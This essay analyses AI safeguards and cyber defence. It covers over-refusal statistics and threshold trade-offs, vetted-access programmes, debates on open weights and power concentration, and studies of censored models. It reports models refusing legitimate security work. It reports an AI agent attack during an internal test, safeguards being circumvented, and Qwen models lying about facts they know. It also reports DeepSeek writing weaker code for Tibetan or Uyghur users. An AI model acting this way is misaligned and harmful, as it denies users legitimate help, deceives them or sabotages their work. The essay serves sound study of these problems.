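In his letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng points out that a closed model launched the attack, other closed models failed to help because of their safeguards, and an open model assisted the defence. He calls this a clear example of why open models make cyber defence easier "and thus increase safety". He also argues that much AI safety work is now meant to stoke fear, so that regulation will protect the companies already in the market.

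David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that limiting American models on tasks Chinese models handle easily only makes America less competitive. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote more tentatively, in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, that there is a risk that constraints meant to make people safer are having the opposite effect.

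Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also sent its feedback to the providers.

The two readings differ less than they seem to, because Ng accepts some safeguards. He wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests and requests for detailed directions for hurting people. Beyond that, he would emphasise responsible use, because a model, like a hammer, can only be made so safe. But a classifier can mistake a request to analyse an attack for a clearly criminal one, so his exception could reproduce the problem he complains about.

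Hugging Face's reading fits the evidence better. Ng is right that an open model made this defence easier, but to conclude that open models increase safety, he would also have to account for how much they help attackers, which can't be measured from one incident in which the attack involved a closed model.

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face because nothing blocked the requests and the data stayed in-house. Only the second benefit required having the weights, since a provider could have turned off its filter for Hugging Face.

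### Why a screen confuses attack with defence

Suppose a defender finds a strange command in a company's logs and asks a model what the command does. An attacker who has copied the same command from a forum might ask the same question. A classifier that reads only the question must treat both people alike. Asking people to explain why they want to know doesn't solve this, because an attacker can claim to be a defender.

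Even writing about an attack can trigger a refusal. Willison reports that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, would not proofread his article about the incident and passed him to a weaker model.

The problem gets worse when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its screen catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. The screen stops 950 attacks, but it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. Of the 10,940 requests it blocks, about 91% are legitimate.

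Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows where it comes from:

malicious blocks : legitimate blocks = (malicious requests : legitimate requests) × (catch rate ÷ false-block rate)

Here the last term is 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95. A block therefore multiplies the odds that the request was malicious by 95. But the odds started at 1 to 999, so they rise only to 95 to 999, or about 1 to 10.5.

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the company chooses the *threshold*, the score above which it blocks a request. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent people. The figures below are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

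| Threshold | Attacks caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Attacks missed | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 (80%) | 999 (0.1%) | 200 | 56% |
| Middle | 950 (95%) | 9,990 (1%) | 50 | 91% |
| Low | 990 (99%) | 49,950 (5%) | 10 | 98% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 150 more attacks but blocks 8,991 more legitimate requests, or about 60 for each additional attack stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one blocks 999 more legitimate requests for each additional attack stopped. Every threshold involves this trade-off, though a better classifier would improve it.

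Whether the screen is worthwhile depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Most people who get a wrongful refusal lose a minute or two, while a successful attack can shut down a hospital, so sixty wrongful refusals might be acceptable. But some of the 950 blocked attackers will reword the request or switch to an open-weight model, so the screen won't stop all of them.

The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose 10,000 of the legitimate requests come from security workers, and the screen blocks 9,000 of those and only 990 of the other 989,000. Security workers are then refused 90% of the time and everyone else about 0.1%. The total is still 9,990, so the false-block rate is still 1%, and a company that tracked only that rate would not notice the difference. Something like this seems to have happened to Hugging Face.

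### Measuring over-refusal

It is hard to measure how often models refuse legitimate requests, partly because a model can give a worse answer without refusing. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tried to measure both refusals and worse answers, and asked whether these problems affect speakers of some languages more than others.

They compared four open-weight models with abliterated copies of the same models. They used harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, of the sort that asks how to kill a frozen computer program. They took 100 questions from each of three collections and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which made 1,800 questions with the English originals. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two models had given the more helpful answer. For a language *L*, the cost of safety training is

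Cost(L) = P(the judge prefers the abliterated model's answer, in language L)

and the extra cost of not using English is Cost(L) − Cost(English). A cost of 57% therefore doesn't mean that the model refused 57% of the questions. It means that the judge preferred the abliterated copy's answer that often.

For Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, refusals hindered users more in the other languages than in English. The differences were smaller for Llama 3.3. Speakers of the other languages often also got less protection from harmful answers.

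Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the original models refused barely more often than the abliterated copies, but the judge still found the originals' answers less helpful, mainly because they were less practical and covered less. Counting refusals, the usual way to measure over-refusal, would miss this difference.

Qwen 3, by contrast, had a higher cost in English (57.4%) than in the four other languages for which Yoon and colleagues give figures (44.1% to 55.6%). They don't consider the lower cost good news for users of those languages, because the model's safety training also protected them less. The training seems to have worked mainly in English, so both its benefits and its costs were greater there.

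Yoon and colleagues found little sign on ordinary tasks that abliteration damages a model more in some languages than in others, a possible objection to their method. They also trained two small Qwen models from the same starting point, giving only one of them safety examples, and the loss from safety training was again largest in English. This supports their method, but it reproduces only the Qwen 3 exception. The finding that the loss is usually larger in other languages still depends on the abliterated copies.

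The judge seems fairly reliable. A native speaker of each language (English, Korean and Chinese) checked about 100 comparisons. When neither the speaker nor the judge called a tie, both picked the same answer 88% to 93% of the time.

The study could cover only open-weight models, since outsiders cannot abliterate closed ones, and its questions were not specifically about security. The evidence on security workers is more limited. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had encountered high refusal rates across the leading models, but gives no refusal rate for legitimate work.

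OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting round a login. OpenAI chose these requests because they were risky, and many were for things it would not want the public model to do, so the test doesn't measure how often the model refuses ordinary defensive work.

### Letting checked defenders through

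If a company can't tell from the text of a request who is asking, it can check people's identity and work. These checks change the share of screened requests that are malicious. If only one request in every 100,000 were malicious after the checks, the middle threshold would block about 1,050 legitimate requests for each attack it stopped, and the company would have good reason to relax it.

This is a form of structured access, and it existed before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic had a free Cyber Verification Program for its Opus and Sonnet models, and gave selected organisations its stronger Mythos models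 through a separate scheme, Project Glasswing.

OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the attack. Hugging Face didn't name the providers that had blocked it, so outsiders can't tell whether earlier approval would have prevented the blocks.

Both companies then expanded what they offered. On 10 August OpenAI announced two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the screens around GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders and covers incident response, the work Hugging Face was doing. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further to be better at specialised hacking tasks and less likely to refuse them. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them attest that the work is authorised. From September it also required individuals to log in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for a criminal to take over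 a trusted account.

OpenAI's test shows why it needed two levels. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the advanced hacking requests with the classifiers on and only 2.0% with them off, because its own refusal training stopped nearly all the rest. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. A company that wants to help professional testers therefore has to change the model as well as the classifiers, whereas an investigator with a log to analyse may only need the classifiers turned off.

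Anthropic merged its two schemes on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, analysing malicious software, checking for flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations only | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
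| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated hacking operations, five times each. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Those for Defense Access blocked 46 at some point, and those for Red Team Access blocked none. These operations were attacks, so Anthropic intended Defense Access to block most of them. Again, the test doesn't measure what share of defensive work gets blocked by mistake, but Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into such mistakes.

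The schemes were already growing before July, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have caused the changes. OpenAI partly credits complaints from security researchers that an earlier model kept refusing them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

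Some evidence suggests that restricted access helps defenders on a large scale. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. The number comes from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Even so, the number is hard to reconcile with the idea that closed models are useless for defence.

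### Whom the programmes leave out

A small security company may struggle to qualify for the higher tiers. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with professional certificates and supplies proof of recent work. Independent researchers can't apply for this tier. A consultant who wants to use Claude on a client's systems needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

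Some applicants will be refused because of where they work or whom they work for. In October Anthropic listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including the laws of its country, the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access, and having mainly military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible worries about misuse, but they also mean that some defenders may have no way to qualify because of the country they work in, even if their work is honest.

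The terms of access can also deter defenders. OpenAI's agreement for trusted access requires most customers to cover the costs if someone misuses their access and harms a third party, and it removes the usual limit on what they might owe. A bank's lawyers may accept this, but a two-person firm or a volunteer who maintains free software has more reason to hesitate.

Delays in approval are a particular problem in emergencies. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted a weekend, so a company that applied for Defense Access after discovering an intruder might wait through most of the attack, even if Anthropic met its two-day target. To have access in time, a company has to apply before an attack, and the organisations least prepared for one are also the least likely to have applied.

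Approved access doesn't keep a defender's data in-house, either. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. The requirement is reasonable for a programme that relies on monitoring, but an investigator's log may contain live passwords. Hugging Face counted keeping those passwords in-house as an advantage of using GLM-5.2.

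Defenders can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to them. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got round Fable's safeguards against hacking. A company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines could have kept using it. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

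OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An approved employee can turn dishonest, and a verified identity is only indirect evidence of someone's intentions. OpenAI can still suspend an account when it notices misuse.

Some people can't use open-weight models either, because running them requires owning or renting the hardware. In a comment on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a small company could analyse such an attack without a very large server. Another replied that four compact machines would run GLM-5.2 well enough and would not cost a fortune. Even if that is right, the company would need to buy the machines and have someone who knew how to use them before the attack began.

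## Whether restricted access concentrates power

A company that vets defenders decides who qualifies, and it keeps the unrestricted model for itself. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that laws requiring such an arrangement could lead to "the destruction of society". He is right that exclusive control of a very powerful model would be dangerous, but publishing weights only partly solves this, because the same companies still have the computers, data and staff needed to build the next model.

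### Howard's argument

Howard wrote the essay in July 2023 as a critique of a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*. The white paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and an authority to enforce them, perhaps by licensing developers. Howard points out that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, though one of them, Yo Shavit, helped him strengthen the critique. He reasons as follows:

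1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that people will never use it to do harm.
2. A law that demands such a guarantee therefore leaves the public with a narrow service, such as a chat window, while the full model stays inside the company.
3. People with the full model gain a large advantage. They can retrain it, study its workings and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows.
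4. Everyone who wants money or power then looks for a way in. Some steal the weights, or bribe or blackmail people who have them. Others train a rival model, or get themselves jobs at the companies and government departments that control access.
5. Society splits into groups that have the most powerful technology in history and groups that don't. Howard believes that only violence has ever undone such gaps, and that AI surveillance might make even violence useless.

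This argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. Howard accepts that if progress stalls, strict rules would merely be unnecessary and give some companies a comfortable market. Yet he says "we have time", citing a forecast that puts the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. If that forecast is right, the catastrophe he describes is remote too. His better reason for not hurrying is that bad rules are hard to repeal once somebody profits from them. He cites an article that makes this point about leaded petrol, which stayed on sale long after people knew lead was poisonous.

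### Does safety require a closed model?

Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, even if it is closed, since people jailbreak closed models too. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would have to ban both open and closed models, so regulators have to decide how much risk to accept. Developers can reduce the danger without eliminating it. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data without dangerous biology, and the models performed normally on unrelated subjects.

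The white paper also did not ask for a guarantee. In a passage Howard quotes, it says it may be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities until safe deployment is "demonstrably feasible". Howard replies that an open model can never offer the same assurance as a closed one, because anyone can fine-tune it. He is probably right about hacking, where filtering the training data works badly. If so, the rule would keep strong coding models closed for a long time, as he fears.

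The public's access has improved since he wrote. In 2023 developers offered fine-tuning only for older, weaker models, whereas OpenAI now lets customers fine-tune GPT-5. But companies still keep some of their strongest systems for themselves or chosen partners. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic gave its Mythos models only to selected organisations.

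Companies keep model weights private for commercial reasons as well as for safety. As NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out, closed companies sell access to their models, so publishing the weights would give away the product. Repealing every safety rule would therefore not make them publish.

### What publishing weights leaves concentrated

Suppose a large company and a local newspaper have the same AI model. If the company can run a million copies at once and the newspaper can run only ten, the company has a hundred thousand times as much AI labour. Anyone trying to seize a market or a government would care about this difference as well as how capable each copy is.

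The gap is even wider in building models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of training a new model at $10 million to $100 million and cited a projection that it would reach $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. They also expected high-quality data to become scarcer, and found that the most skilled researchers mostly worked for a few leading companies. They concluded that nearly all frontier advances would come from those companies, whatever anyone published.

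Howard relies on the history of open-source software, where volunteers built much of what the internet runs on. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, accepts that open software arguably decentralised power, but argues (2026) that people wrongly assume the same of AI, and calls this "narrative arbitrage". The computer scientist Yoav Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks that a variety of open models may reduce the concentration of power, but adds that people in the debate sometimes ignore money. Open-source software thrives on contributed labour, but AI also needs data centres, which volunteers can hardly supply.

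Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes frontier development as an accumulation of small improvements, which rewards large organisations that can afford to keep expanding. The data that matters is also moving from the public web into fields such as law and healthcare, where outsiders will find it harder to copy.

Publishing a model can even strengthen its developer. Seger and colleagues note that outsiders improve the model for free, the company adds the best improvements to its own products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. The researcher David Gray Widder says in Axios' *Stanford study outlines risks and benefits of open AI models* (2024) that Mark Zuckerberg has told investors the same about PyTorch, Meta's free software for building AI.

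Open publishing is also fairly concentrated. The newsletter Technically reports that 70% of the developers who made new models from existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026 started from Alibaba's Qwen. One of Howard's main worries is that whoever controls the model through which people get their information can "shape what people believe", and this worry applies to Qwen too. Qwen 2.5 refused a politically sensitive question about China, and developers who build on such a model may inherit its refusals. They can retrain it, which they can't do with a closed model, but they have to notice the problem first.

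### What it does give people

Open weights give people an alternative to the leading AI companies. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, argues that open models can change the market without beating those companies, as long as they give buyers "a credible right to exit". A customer who can move to a reasonably good open model is harder to overcharge. This claim is more modest than Howard's and more convincing, because it doesn't require equality.

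The same goes for countries. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open weights free countries from depending on AI that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The American export controls that blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 show that this worry is plausible.

Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, reports that open models already do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money. Krikorian is the technology chief of Mozilla, which campaigns for open software and produced the figures, so the figures deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, open models have spread the use of AI widely but left most of the revenue, and therefore the means to build the next generation of models, with closed companies. NDTV adds that large companies' use of open models has reportedly fallen because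 they will pay more for support and the best performance.

### How much a few months' lead is worth

In October 2026, closed models held the top eight places on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of language models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. NDTV cites an estimate that open models lag by about four months, while Astral Codex Ten puts the lag at six months and predicts it will stay about the same.

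Whether six months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that ability, on some measure, doubles every *T* months and that open models are *L* months behind. The leader's advantage is then

R = 2^(L/T)

If ability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as capable. These figures are illustrations, since no single measure captures ability and a doubled score needn't mean doubled power. But they show how the gap in ability could become enormous while the lag stayed at six months. Howard expects this kind of acceleration because people with the best model can use it to build the next one.

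On the danger of an AI takeover, Astral Codex Ten argues that companies' lead over open models is reassuring, because the threat from open models would be limited if companies had their own, more advanced systems under control. Howard fears those same companies. A lead large enough to contain every dangerous open model might also let its holder dominate everyone else, so anyone who relies on that lead for protection has to trust whoever holds it.

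The lag also depends on a few developers continuing to publish. Meta built its reputation among developers on the open Llama models, released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and in August promised to publish Spark's weights. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg argued that leaving AI to a few companies is itself a danger. NDTV notes that Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and hurts rivals that charge for access. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but a company that publishes weights because it helps its business may stop if it no longer does.

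### Thieves and rivals

Howard predicted that people shut out of the best models would find other ways to get them, and rivals have done so. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have trained and published strong models, and OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese firms of *distillation*, training a cheaper model on a more expensive one's answers. If they are right, rivals can copy much of a model's ability even when they can only chat with it.

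This success counts against the rest of the argument, because if rivals can catch up to within months, exclusive control doesn't last long. Howard's list of who would have full models under strict rules includes governments, big companies and organised crime, but also anyone who gets a copy from a friend or downloads one from a criminal website. It would be odd to say that power was concentrated among so many people. The more plausible version of his worry is that criminals and powerful institutions would have full models while law-abiding people went without.

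He also argues that limits on training can't work without monitoring everyone's computers, because people could link their gaming machines over the internet and train a model together. Such a group would struggle to match a leading company if Seger and colleagues are right about the money, data and staff required. A government that cared only about the most capable models might therefore need to monitor only large data centres. But it would be harder to rely on this narrower monitoring if cheaper training methods let a group build a dangerous model that was less capable than the leading ones.

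### Balance, or more people who can do great harm

Howard hopes that if everyone has powerful AI, the many people who want to protect others will outmatch the few who want to hurt them. He compares this to the Enlightenment's bet on giving ordinary people education and the vote. However, a vote has little effect unless many others vote the same way, whereas one person with a dangerous enough tool can do great harm alone.

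Some invented numbers show what his hope requires. If *n* groups have a dangerous ability, and each has an independent chance *p* of using it catastrophically in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If five groups each have a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. With 10,000 groups, each a hundred times less likely to cause harm, that chance is 63%. To keep the risk at 4.9%, each of the 10,000 would have to be 2,000 times less dangerous than each of the five.

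Howard would reply that *p* is not fixed, because wider access also means more defenders, who make each attack less likely to succeed. This can work well in software, where one person's repair can protect millions of computers. Seger and colleagues doubt that the benefit extends to highly capable AI models, partly because flaws in a model are slow and expensive to study and often have no simple fix.

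Howard could also fairly object that the formula treats all catastrophes as equal. Five groups with exclusive control might do something that 10,000 competing groups could not, such as ending democratic government for good. The choice is then between a higher chance of terrible attacks and a higher chance of permanent domination, and nobody has reliable estimates of either. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, but objects that the debate seldom examines the assumption that central control is the safe response.

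### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries in *d/acc* (2025) that badly built superintelligent AI could bring either doom or the irreversible disempowerment of humanity. The name stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", the idea that society should develop technology faster but favour technology that protects people over technology that helps them attack.

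Buterin's example is Switzerland. The news site Unchained explains that mountains made it hard for Swiss communities to conquer each other, which helped keep political power local. Better cybersecurity and privacy tools might have a similar effect, and he wants a security-focused open-source movement to build them.

Mountains help only with defence, while a general-purpose AI model can be used for both attack and defence. The Swiss example therefore supports publishing a tool that finds and repairs software flaws more than it supports publishing every capable model. This places Buterin's position between Howard's and Seger's. It favours decentralisation, but the case for any particular release depends on whether it helps defenders more than attackers.

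According to the news site Coinlive, Buterin, a committed decentraliser, proposed a global "soft pause" that would work through industrial computing hardware, alongside legal liability for people who build, supply and use AI. Someone would have to control the pause, so he accepts some concentrated power when he thinks the danger is great enough.

### Sharing power while keeping weights private

Seger and colleagues distinguish four kinds of power that people tend to treat as one when they talk about "democratising" AI. Publishing model weights affects each one differently.

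| Kind of power | What publishing weights does | What else could spread it |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI | Helps most here, though few outsiders can afford frontier work | Education and access to cloud computing |
| Using AI | Lets people adapt a model to their needs | Trusted users who run a risky system for everyone's benefit |
| Profiting from AI | Saves users money and creates competitors, within limits | Taxes, or binding promises to give away exceptional profits |
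| Governing AI | Helps least here | Citizens' assemblies, public seats on company boards, regulation |

People can benefit from an AI system without having access to it. For example, someone could use a drug-discovery system to invent poisons, so a few trusted scientists might run it and make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

Seger and colleagues suggest that an AI company could issue a *golden share*, which can outvote all its other shares. A trust would hold it, and a committee of ordinary people, elected or chosen by lot, would run the trust. They also suggest that an independent body decide which researchers get access to closed models, because companies might otherwise favour researchers friendly to them.

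These measures address decisions that open weights don't affect, such as whether to build a dangerous system at all. But most of them need a company to give up control voluntarily or a government to make it do so. Seger and colleagues also suggest registering as a public benefit corporation, but that doesn't require any public involvement, and Anthropic already had that status in 2023. Regulation moves power to the regulator, and Howard warns that a board licensing frontier models might become the most powerful group in the world. Seger and colleagues recognise that industry could capture such a body.

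A golden share also protects the public only while courts enforce it. Someone who has downloaded a model keeps it even if the company changes its rules or the government turns authoritarian. Published weights cannot be recalled, which is the main safety objection to them, but this also protects users from a government or company that wants to take access away.

Seger seems to take this concern seriously. Now at the Tony Blair Institute, she told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*. This fits her 2023 paper, which argued that openness had done more good than harm so far. The paper opposed publishing a model only if its risks outweighed its benefits, and held that even such a model might become safe to publish once society had better defences.

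### Regulating use instead of development

Howard's alternative is to regulate the use of models, not their training. He argues that if someone uses a general-purpose tool to hurt people, the law should punish that person, and the toolmaker should be liable only if it was negligent or contributed directly. He would add checks on high-risk uses such as medicine, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it.

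This suits many ordinary harms. If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong doses, the patients know which hospital treated them, inspectors can examine the system and the hospital can pay compensation. It works less well when nobody can find the culprit. A penalty deters someone who is weighing up the costs only if

q × F > G

where *q* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the person expects to gain. A $1 million fine easily deters a $50,000 fraud if the police catch one offender in five. If they catch one in a hundred, the expected fine is only $10,000. The fine would have to exceed $5 million to deter anyone, and few fraudsters could pay it. People who run a model on their own computers leave the developer no record, so *q* may be very low.

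Some harms are also too large for any penalty to repair. A court can't compensate the victims of a pandemic with the savings of the person who started it, and a terrorist who expects to die won't be deterred by prison. Seger and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce liability before a developer releases a model. Regulation can prevent an open release, though it costs more to comply with and industry may capture it. Buterin's version of liability would also cover developers, giving them a reason to be careful even when the user can't be found, but it still applies only after the harm.

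Howard also claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face is a strong counterexample, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. Howard could answer that testing counts as use. But then regulating use would have to include regulating what developers do inside their own laboratories, which is close to the regulation of development he opposes.

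Howard's most promising idea is to protect the things an attacker needs. If a benchtop DNA printer could help someone make a dangerous virus, governments could secure the printers, which would be far less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. Securing them doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is or which model gave the advice. Howard expects AI to help find the weak points, since "if AI can't identify it, then it can't use it".

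He admits that finding a weak point is only the start. Defenders still have to repair it before someone exploits it. Restricting access to equipment also works better against biological weapons than against hacking, because making a virus requires physical materials and machines that suppliers can refuse to sell, while hacking requires only a computer and an internet connection.

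## Whether training a model to withhold makes the model itself more dangerous

The arguments about defenders and power concern who gets to use a model. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, worries instead that training an AI to say false or politically approved things makes the AI itself dangerous. Experiments partly support this. Training a model on false answers can make it less honest about other things, but there is little evidence that training it to refuse openly does the same.

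### Musk's argument

In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he was worried ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct", according to Fortune (2023). He planned a rival called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI", because he thought an AI that wants to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, quotes a later and stronger remark: "Rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI."

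One of Musk's illustrations is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he tells it, HAL is ordered to take the astronauts to a mysterious object and to keep them from knowing about it, and it satisfies both orders by killing them.

HAL is fiction, so the story isn't evidence, but it illustrates the argument. According to the argument, a developer rewards a model for saying something other than what it has learned is true. The model picks up deception as a general habit, and a more capable model with the same habit then deceives people about something that matters much more than politics. Experiments can test whether the habit spreads, but they can't yet show what a far more capable model would do with it.

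Even if the habit does spread, honesty isn't enough to make a model safe. A perfectly truthful model could explain how to make a nerve agent. Wanting to understand something doesn't guarantee kindness towards it either, since biologists who want to understand frogs sometimes dissect them.

### Four ways of not answering

Suppose someone asks a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The model could fail to tell them in four ways:

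- It could refuse openly, saying that it won't discuss the subject.
- It could evade the question by describing the history of the square and leaving out the killings.
- It could assert a falsehood, such as that nobody died.
- It could lack the knowledge, because its developer left the subject out of the training data.

Training can keep the same fact from a user in several ways, and each would teach the model something different. An open refusal is honest because the model tells the user it is withholding help. An evasive answer hides that something is missing, even if every sentence in it is true. A false answer contradicts what the model has learned, which is the situation Musk describes. A model that lacks the knowledge has nothing to conceal, although it may guess.

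### Chinese models that deny facts they know

Chinese models are a good place to look for the habit Musk fears, because their developers train them to follow political rules. The audit *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error message or an empty answer. But DeepSeek writes out its reasoning before it answers, and material in the reasoning was often missing from the answer or had a more official slant there, which is mostly evasion by the definitions above. The gap was widest for prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to act together.

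Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for outright falsehoods. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, the treatment of the Uyghurs, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B all 960 questions five times each and kept the 100 it answered least accurately, using 90 of them for the final test. To grade the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini and checked those facts with a second model.

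The Qwen models refused to answer some questions, gave evasive answers to others and gave false answers to many. When asked how Chinese policy had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B answered that the government had always protected them. But the models sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

A second experiment makes this more convincing. A smaller Qwen3 model produced 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to China, it produced 73%. The examples can't have taught it the missing facts, so it must already have had them.

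These figures don't show how often Chinese models lie. Casademunt and colleagues chose the questions because Qwen did badly on them, and favoured questions it answered with a mixture of truths and falsehoods over ones it always refused. Three larger models, from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, also scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on the same questions, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

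The study didn't test whether the dishonesty spreads to other subjects. But when the researchers showed a censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, it picked out the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. Political training had evidently not destroyed its ability to tell true from false. This makes the lies easier to detect, but it also fits Musk's description, since the model was making statements it could classify as false.

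Training on ordinary chat examples also made the models more truthful about China, which suggests that the habit of withholding is fairly shallow. But when DeepSeek had written the answers to the same chat questions, the training made the models less truthful, so the effect seems to depend on who wrote the answers rather than on their subject.

### Insecure code for Tibet

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which describes what looks like a case of political training affecting unrelated work. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, such as handling a database. Each prompt also included details about who the code was for, such as a bank, an American company or a group run by Uyghurs, which had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of these details, ran every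 prompt five times and had another model rate each answer for security flaws. It ran the published weights itself, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the results.

When the prompt didn't mention Tibet, Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. Mentioning Falun Gong or the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure.

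When R1 wrote payment software for a Tibetan financial institution, it put secret values directly into the code, which wasn't even valid in its programming language. R1 still wrote that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". A website it built for a Uyghur group had no working login system, which left members' data open to anyone. A football fan club's website also had flaws, but they were much milder.

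R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined. This restriction is political and unfair, but at least the user knows about it. A Uyghur group might not find out that its website was unprotected until somebody stole its members' details.

How much of the Tibet result could be luck? Each combination produced 250 answers, so at the normal rate about 48 would be vulnerable, and 27.2% is 68. For *n* independent answers with a flaw rate of *p*, the typical chance variation is

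σ = √(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(250 × 0.19 × 0.81) ≈ 6.2

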